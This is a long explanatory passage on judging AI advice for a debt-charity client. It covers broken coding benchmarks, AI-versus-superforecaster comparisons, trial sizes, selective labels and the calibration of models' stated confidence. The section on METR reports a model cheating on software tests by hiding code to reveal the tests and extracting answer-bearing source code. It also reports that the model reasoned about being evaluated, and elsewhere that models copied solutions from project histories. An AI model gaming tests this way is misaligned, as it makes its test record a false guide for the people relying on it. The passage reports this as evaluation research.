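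OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct work. Human reviewers also judged that for 9.4 per cent of the tasks the main fault was tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these tests because it competes on them, but outsiders also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some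 models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

The charity's eligibility test could fail in the same ways. If the charity uses published example cases, the answers may have been in the AI's training data. If it uses its own files, it must remove the official's decision letter before giving the files to the AI. And if the answer counted as correct is what the adviser recommended at the time, she will score 100 per cent whatever her ability.

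Honest mistakes in marking also affect the result. Suppose the charity records the wrong decision for a random 10 per cent of its 200 clients. On a yes-or-no question, each mistake swaps who counts as right, so the expected split of 40 to 20 becomes 38 to 22 and p rises from about 0.01 to about 0.05, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Mistakes that favour one side can create a difference that isn't there.

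### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

A system may also do well on a test without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

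| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. They are unstable partly because they depend on few tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR says that discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data for several of the long tasks.

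Counting cheating as failure usually makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a system. A hidden answer sheet exists only in the test, so an AI that found the official's decision in Ana's file has given no evidence that it could have predicted that decision. The 11.3-hour figure may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

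METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently with real users, which would make its test record a poor guide, though this finding doesn't show that the model does so. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough to catch. It would worry more if later models appeared much better behaved, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. The charity can reduce the risk that a model recognises a test by mixing test questions with real ones and sending them through the same form that clients use.

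### The public record in forecasting

Forecasting avoids several of these faults. If someone asks what oil will cost in September, the answer cannot be in any model's training data, and in September everyone can look it up. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gives this as an advantage of FutureEval, its test of AI forecasters.

The advantage disappears when developers test on events that have already happened, because the system may find the outcome while searching for background. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that slightly outperformed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions that had already resolved. Its developers acknowledged that some answers might have leaked into its search results. They also tested it on 64 live questions, which they said were too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus.

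ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on unresolved questions. Its scoring starts from the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The benchmark then adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result to an index. According to Epoch AI, a perfect forecaster scores 100 on this index and an uninformed guess scores 50.

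In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system came from the company Cassi AI. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that on 11 August it scored 76.6 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while the superforecasters scored 75.6.

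The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and their market score rests on 57 questions, none of which the AI systems answered, so the comparison is not paired. The Institute adjusts for this statistically, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections to the human side of the comparison are reasonable.

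Dominus raises a different problem, which is that the forecasters could all see a recent market price for each question. Copying that price would score about 70.9, most of the way from the 50 that a guess would score to Cassi's 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. After allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

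In the Metaculus Cup, people and AIs forecast the same events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers only about four months. The cup also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a program that can update its forecasts at any hour.

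*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the comparison most like the charity's. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 (p = 0.935), which is almost no evidence that either team was better.

The lack of a statistically significant difference between the AI and the adviser after 50 questions doesn't prove that they were equal, either. Almost any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable after a small enough trial. To show that the AI is *at least as good* as its adviser, the charity should decide beforehand how large a deficit it could accept, perhaps 3 points, and collect cases until the interval excludes any larger deficit.

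A track record also applies only to the systems that produced it. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots into one team, instead of only the best ten, the team trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The claim Ana may read, that AI now forecasts as well as the experts, is based on a few specialised systems, and the adviser on her phone is probably not one of them.

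## How can advice be checked when outcomes come late, vary by chance or lack a comparison?

If Ana follows advice to enter a six-year repayment plan and it collapses in the third year, the advice may have been bad or she may have lost her shifts at work. Nobody will know how she would have done if she had chosen insolvency instead. Researchers can partly remedy all of these problems, but only for groups of clients, not for Ana alone.

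### Outcomes that come late

When the result that matters is years away, researchers often measure something earlier that usually goes with it, which statisticians call a surrogate outcome. The charity might record whether a client's plan is still running after six months. If most plans that last six months are eventually completed, this looks like a good early sign.

An early result that reliably predicted the final outcome in old cases can still mislead about new advice. Suppose that with the charity's human advisers, 80 per cent of plans last six months and three quarters of those are completed, so 60 per cent succeed overall. The AI recommends smaller payments over a longer period, and 90 per cent of its plans last six months. Only 60 per cent of those are completed, because clients have more years in which to fall ill or lose work. The AI's overall success rate is therefore 54 per cent,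 6 points lower than the human advisers' rate, even though its six-month figure was 10 points higher.

So the charity needs evidence that when a change in advice improved the early result, the late one improved too. A correlation between the two across clients isn't enough. The charity should also watch for harm that the early result doesn't measure, such as a client leaving her flat unheated to keep up her payments.

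Some researchers avoid the wait by comparing advice with a theory of good decisions. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) collects the prompts people write when they want help with money and uses a calibrated economic model to evaluate the advice they get. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports a finding by the economist Taha Choukhmane that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what is optimal in standard economic models. This evidence is useful only to the extent that the models are right about what is good for people. The research also found that AI has difficulty adjusting spending after a shock to income, a worrying weakness for someone who works shifts.

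Another early measure is whether people understand their finances better. Ross, So and Lo (2026, *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*) report three preregistered studies in which purpose-built chatbots durably corrected financial misconceptions. Correcting them is probably a step towards better decisions, though Ross and colleagues note that with traditional financial education, a gap persists between what people know and what they do.

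Even after a long wait, the outcome might not show whether some advice was good. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a Korean experiment on pension choices in which people saw recommendations from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o. The two recommendations can't both be best for the same saver, but it might take thirty years to see which portfolio grew more, and the result would depend on how the stock market happened to perform over that period.

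### Outcomes that vary by chance

Good advice only improves a client's odds. Suppose that 60 per cent of the charity's clients are free of problem debt two years after deciding unaided, and that good advice would raise this to 65 per cent. To detect the difference, the charity would compare a group with the advice to a group without it. The number of clients it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

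Here $p_1$ is 0.60 and $p_2$ is 0.65. The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when the advice makes none. The 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance (its "power") of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets measures the variation between clients, which is large because each client either is or isn't free of problem debt.

The charity would need about 2,940 clients. At 400 a year, it would take more than seven years to enrol them and another two to learn how the last ones had done. By then, the developer would have retired the model. Because the formula divides by the square of the improvement, detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many clients.

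The result would also be an average over all clients. Only about one client in six has an income that changes from week to week, as Ana's does. To learn as much about those clients as about the whole group, the charity would need a trial six times as large.

Ana can learn almost nothing from her own experience about whether the AI's advice helps. Suppose she starts with even odds that following the advice raises her chance of being free of problem debt in two years from 60 to 65 per cent, rather than leaving it at 60. If she follows it and is free of problem debt two years later, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.65/0.60, so the probability that the advice helps rises from 50 to 52 per cent. If she is still in problem debt, it multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.40, and the probability falls to 47 per cent. She would probably feel much surer than that in either case.

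Ana can't make up for this by trying again, since she makes the choice once and her life will be different afterwards. If the advice never harms anyone, then of every 100 people who follow it, 60 would have done well without it, 35 do badly despite it and 5 do well because of it. Even if Ana does well, she can't tell whether she is one of the 5.

### The option nobody took

Bail decisions show most clearly what such records lack. A judge releases some defendants until trial and keeps others in jail. Someone then builds an algorithm to predict who will fail to appear in court, and wants to know whether it would have chosen better than the judge. But only released defendants can fail to appear, so the records don't show whether the jailed defendants would have appeared. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the earlier decisions determined which cases have a known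 outcome (a "label").

Suppose the judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released, or 20 per cent, missed their court date. The algorithm would also have released 700 people, including 600 whom the judge released. Of those 600, 90 missed court. The judge jailed the other 100, so the records cannot show how many of them would have missed court. If none would have, the algorithm's failure rate is 90/700, or 13 per cent. If all would have, it is 190/700, or 27 per cent. The algorithm beats the judge only if fewer than 50 of the 100 would have missed court.

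Released defendants who look the same on paper may be a poor guide to what these 100 would have done if released. The judge may have jailed the 100 for reasons that never reached the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case they are riskier than the people they resemble, and the comparison will make the algorithm look better than it is.

Ana's choice is slightly easier to study because both options lead to a recorded result, although the charity doesn't know how each client would have done under the other option. If people in repayment plans did better than people who went through insolvency, this may only be because the advisers recommended plans to clients with steady wages.

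Anecdotes also lack a comparison. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who found signs of a heart defect in an infant and credits an AI tool that checks her work. Without it, she says, the child "would have just gone home". She may well be right, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. But the story can't show how often the tool leads clinicians to refer healthy children to specialists, or how many such defects clinicians find without it.

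For some decisions, other people's outcomes may not provide the missing comparison either. Philosophers call a choice "transformative" when a person cannot know in advance how much she would value its outcomes, and their usual example is becoming a parent. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) argues that AI cannot identify the best option in such choices because the data needed to predict how much she would value the outcomes often don't exist. Ana's choice is mostly more ordinary, so the results of similar clients are at least relevant to her.

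### Estimating an untried policy from old files

If the charity's advisers sometimes recommended different options to similar clients, their files contain some evidence about how the AI's recommendations would have worked out. The idea is to find the past clients who happened to do what the AI would have recommended, and to give more weight to the kinds of client for whom this was rare. The estimated success rate, if every client followed the AI, is

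$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{e(a_i \mid x_i)}\;y_i$$

For client $i$, $x_i$ is what the file recorded before the decision, $a_i$ is the option she took, and $y_i$ is 1 if she was free of problem debt two years later and 0 if not. Given the same file, the AI recommends $\pi(x_i)$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if she took the recommended option and 0 otherwise, and $e(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a client like her took the option she did.

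Take 200 old files.

| Income | Option taken | Clients | Free of problem debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Repayment plan | 75 | 60 |
| Steady | Insolvency | 25 | 18 |
| Changes weekly | Repayment plan | 80 | 32 |
| Changes weekly | Insolvency | 20 | 10 |

Of the 200 clients, 120 (60 per cent) were free of problem debt. The AI would have recommended a plan to everyone with a steady income and insolvency to everyone else. Of the 95 clients who did what it would have recommended, 70 succeeded, or 74 per cent. That figure is too high because 75 of the 95 had steady incomes, compared with half of all clients, and they succeeded more often (60 of 75, against 10 of the other 20). To correct for this, each client with a steady income in a plan should count as 100/75, or 1.33 clients, and each client with a changing income in insolvency as 100/20, or 5. The estimate becomes (60 × 1.33 + 10 × 5)/200,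 or 65 per cent.

This seems to be a 5-point gain, estimated without a trial, but the estimate depends heavily on 20 people. If two of the ten successes among them had gone badly, the estimate would have been 60 per cent, with no gain. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate.

The method also needs strong assumptions. The file must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If the advisers recommended insolvency only to clients who seemed calm and organised, and never wrote this down, the method will attribute to the AI's advice good results that came from the clients' calmness. Every option that the AI recommends must also have had some chance of being chosen by that kind of client. Ana needs a car for work. If none of the 20 people who went through insolvency owned one, the probability of insolvency for clients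 like her is zero, so the formula would have to divide by zero and the files can't show how insolvency would turn out for her. Finally, one client's choice must not change another's result. This would fail if, say, a wave of insolvencies made creditors less willing to agree to plans.

The charity could meet the first two assumptions in future cases by tossing a coin, with the client's consent, whenever its advisers think the two options are equally good. It would then know the probabilities exactly. But the formula would still estimate what happens if the AI gets a complete file and everyone follows its recommendation, though real clients might not supply all that information or take the advice.

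### Access by lottery

The charity could hold a lottery for access to the AI to learn how clients do when they use it in their own way. The six-week waiting list makes this fairly easy to justify, since clients who lose still get the appointment they would have had anyway. The two groups should differ only by chance in income, debts and character, so a large gap between their results is probably due to the AI.

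The charity has to compare everyone it offered the AI, including people who ignored the offer, with everyone it didn't. If it compared only the users with everyone else, the groups would no longer be set by the lottery alone, and organised clients may be more likely both to log in and to repay.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran an experiment of this kind with over 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a language-model chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. Only 17 per cent of those offered it used it. Among all patients offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 per cent, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23 per cent.

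If the offer affected only the people who took it up, the effect on them must have been larger. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points among users. This estimate applies to the kind of patient who chooses to use a chatbot, more often young, male and in work, and may not apply to other patients.

Low take-up also means a trial needs many more people. If the AI raised the success rate by 5 percentage points among the charity's clients who used it, but only 17 per cent of those offered it did, the gap between clients offered the AI and those not offered it would be 0.85 points. The charity would then need about 52,000 clients in each group, instead of the 1,470 it would need if everyone offered the AI used it.

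Chen and colleagues' results show fairly clearly that the chatbot changed decisions, but much less clearly that it improved anyone's health. Patients who were offered it were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they may have sought care elsewhere or stayed at home. The changes in treatment also matched the pattern of the chatbot's advice. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time and attached warnings to most mentions of medicines, which Chen and colleagues attribute to developers' fear of liability. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but the trial can't show how many.

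### Does AI advice improve people's decisions?

Researchers can score a decision without waiting for its consequences if they already know which decision is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the answers in advance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

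Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. For people using the models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and below 44.2 per cent. These people did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

The transcripts show where the advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because users left information out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users who were told of a relevant condition then didn't include it in their answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told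 to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated ones played by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. So if the charity tests its adviser on complete files, or has another AI play the client, it could easily miss the most important failures. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a user has left out. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully.

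In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, on a decision with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed this with the AI, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on both trustworthiness and advice quality. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

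This doesn't prove that the advice had no effect, since Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for "no difference" as weak to moderate. There is also no correct donation, so the trial could show whether advice changed people's choices but not whether it improved them. Still, the charity has good reason not to judge advice by client satisfaction. The AI affirmed what people were already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and participants tended to see advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative.

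The model's advice also depended on the conversation. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Anyone who tested the model only with the direct question would have badly misjudged the advice people got.

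### Does it improve their lives?

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, followed people for longer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, whose chatbot had also offered some suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

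By then the two groups no longer differed in well-being. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had felt slightly worse than the control group.

In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. Following a suggestion about a hobby, which is what the control group received, went with at least as large an improvement as following personal advice. So people who were ready to make changes probably both followed advice and felt better, or people who reported following advice also tended to report feeling better. Without the control group, the personal advice would have seemed to work.

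The trial is a limited test of Raz's condition. The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done by deciding alone. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, which an ordinary chatbot might have sent. Well-being after three weeks is also only a stand-in for whether people decided well, since someone who rightly leaves a bad job may feel worse for months.

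The most detailed comparison between better decisions and better results comes from the clinics where Njeri works, which belong to the Kenyan company Penda Health. Many of their clinicians are clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for a lesser concern and red for a serious one. The clinician makes the final decision.

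In a first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

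Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, that was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts were again more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, and the odds of approval were about 1.7 times as high for each. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

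These raw rates slightly favour the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI. The direction probably changed because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the AI group had 329 patients and the control group had 24. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

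The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients for rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Other factors could explain why better-rated decisions didn't lead to clearly better results. Clinicians often didn't take the advice. In 1,000 cases where the tool gave a red warning, experts judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The ratings may also have overstated how much care improved, because the experts judged written records and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them.

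The charity could get a similar result, with better-rated choices but no visible change in clients' debts after two years. This wouldn't show that the AI had failed Raz's condition, which concerns how well Ana acts on her reasons, because even a well-chosen plan can fail if she falls ill. But the charity would then be relying on its raters to recognise a good choice, so it should at least hide from them which clients had used the AI. It also couldn't apply Penda's safety findings to its clients, because that advice went to trained clinicians who could reject it when it was wrong.

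## Do an AI's own statements of confidence show when to rely on it?

Unlike Penda's clinicians, Ana usually can't tell when the advice is wrong. But an AI adviser can state how confident it is in each answer. If its more confident answers are right more often, she could follow those and treat the others with caution.

### Calibration and resolution

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right.

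Calibration alone does not tell Ana when to defer. Suppose she is judging which of four debt schemes a client qualifies for, and she is right 75 per cent of the time. One system, Flat, states 70 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but she should never defer to it. Another system, Split, states 95 per cent confidence in half of its answers and 45 per cent in the rest, and is right at those rates. Split is also right 70 per cent of the time overall, but if Ana defers only when it states 95 per cent, her accuracy rises to (95 + 75)/2, or 85 per cent.

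Split has resolution, which means that its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Flat has none.

The gain to 85 per cent assumes Ana is equally accurate on both halves. If she is right 95 per cent of the time where Split is confident and 55 per cent of the time elsewhere, her average is still 75 per cent, but deferring doesn't improve it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. People accepted more of the recommendations that came with high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

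The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses for forecasts, can also score confidence. For $n$ answers, where $p_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Flat scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Split scores 0.0475 on its confident half and 0.2475 on the other, an average of 0.1475. If we group the answers by stated confidence, the score separates into three parts:

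$$B = \sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of answers with stated confidence $p_k$, $a_k$ is the share of those that are right, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for both systems. The second sum is resolution, which is zero for Flat and 0.25² = 0.0625 for Split. The last term is 0.21 for both, so resolution accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

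The charity shouldn't choose an adviser by this score alone. A system that guessed among the four schemes at random and stated 25 per cent confidence in each guess would score 0.1875, which is better than Flat's score, although it would be right far less often.

Researchers often measure resolution with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Flat's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Split's is about 0.80.

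### Where the number comes from

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "true". Many commercial developers don't give outsiders these probabilities, but anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

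Repeated agreement can mislead, because a model that has learned an outdated rule about jointly owned cars may give the same wrong answer ten times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the three methods on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. On 50 difficult science questions, agreement correlated most strongly with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for token probabilities). Stated percentages were better for choosing which questions to answer. With so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance, and none of the methods was reliable enough to use alone.

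The form of the statement also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of uncertain cases when it used words, 27 per cent when it could decline to answer, and 80 per cent when it gave a number. For that model, a number was the least informative of the three, though Ana might take it to be the most exact.

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained this way appeared very miscalibrated, though spreading its token probabilities more evenly largely corrected this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the confidence models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, covered a broad range before such training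 and was mostly near the top afterwards.

Language models may sound more certain than they should because people prefer answers that sound certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives another reason. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

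### How well current models do

The accuracy of stated confidence varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions were unanswerable without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and honestly reporting the odds of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was newer than most of the others, so the charity can't assume that an update will preserve calibration.

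*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in the top band of confidence, averaging about 98 per cent, but about 82 per cent of those answers were right. A client using it would therefore see nearly the same stated confidence on right and wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

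*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared kinds of question. The table gives the results when the models stated their confidence after answering. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

| Questions | GPT-5.4: error | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6: error | Claude Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 19.4 | 0.61 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
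| Mathematics | 31.5 | 0.75 | 10.8 | 0.79 |
| Logic puzzles | 28.6 | 0.69 | 47.2 | 0.70 |
| Local news in Marathi | 28.7 | 0.58 | 25.5 | 0.62 |

Translating the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, a language of western India, changed the calibration error only slightly, but questions about local events in the region were much harder for the models to judge. Debt advice also depends on local rules and creditors, so the last row may be a better guide for Ana than the first. Kale limited the answers' length, which may have cut short some of the reasoning on mathematics and logic and made the models look worse.

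The models' stated confidence was usually a poorer guide when they gave it before answering than when they gave it after. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC was 0.50 when it stated its confidence first, the same as Flat's. But on logic puzzles, Claude became more overconfident after working through the problem, so asking afterwards doesn't always help.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An AI is therefore most likely to overstate its confidence on hard questions, where Ana most needs a warning.

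An overconfident system can still be useful if it has resolution, meaning that it tends to state higher confidence when it is going to succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 suitable for analysis, its average stated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, but it resolved only 10.3 per cent. Its stated chances still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 per cent or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

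A mathematician could use those percentages to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would resolve. With only nine successes, even the ranking is uncertain. Selecting problems the model rated highly probably also exaggerated its overconfidence, because those problems tend to include the ones it overrates. Ana would similarly be selecting for overconfidence if she reworded her question until the AI sounded sure.

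If the charity has enough scored cases, it can correct overconfidence itself. Suppose a system states 99 per cent confidence on one group of answers and is right 95 per cent of the time, and states 90 per cent on another group and is right 45 per cent of the time. Once the charity knows this, it can replace the stated figures with the observed ones. This makes the system as useful as Split, but the same correction would not help with Flat.

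### Calibrated overall, wrong about Ana

In the charity's test on past cases, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time overall, but only 55 per cent of the time for clients with changing incomes. If it had stated 90 per cent confidence in every answer, its confidence would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but too low for salaried clients and far too high for Ana.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about topics: a system could be perfectly calibrated overall yet overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. The paper proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires stated confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups. These groups may overlap. Ana, for example, belongs to several, including shift workers, car owners and people who owe money to relatives.

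These hidden errors can affect many users. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searched for kinds of input on which models were unusually badly calibrated. In 18 combinations of model and dataset, it found a group of inputs with a calibration error at least 6 percentage points above the overall error. On average, that group made up 41 per cent of the test examples.

An irrelevant detail can also make an AI less accurate without making it much less confident. *Calibrated?* (2026) added mentions of patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. When the patient was described as homosexual, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, while its confidence barely changed. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed most of those extra errors.

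The charity can check calibration only for groups it has thought to check and has enough cases for. If the charity has files on 12 shift workers with family loans and the AI was right about 9, the AI's true accuracy for such clients could plausibly be from 47 to 91 per cent.

### Declining to answer

A system can also use its confidence to decide whether to answer at all. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases. A system can usually lower its error rate by reducing its coverage, the share of questions it answers, but it then helps fewer people.

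*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores this trade-off as

$$U_\tau = \frac{(1-\tau)C-\tau E}{N}$$

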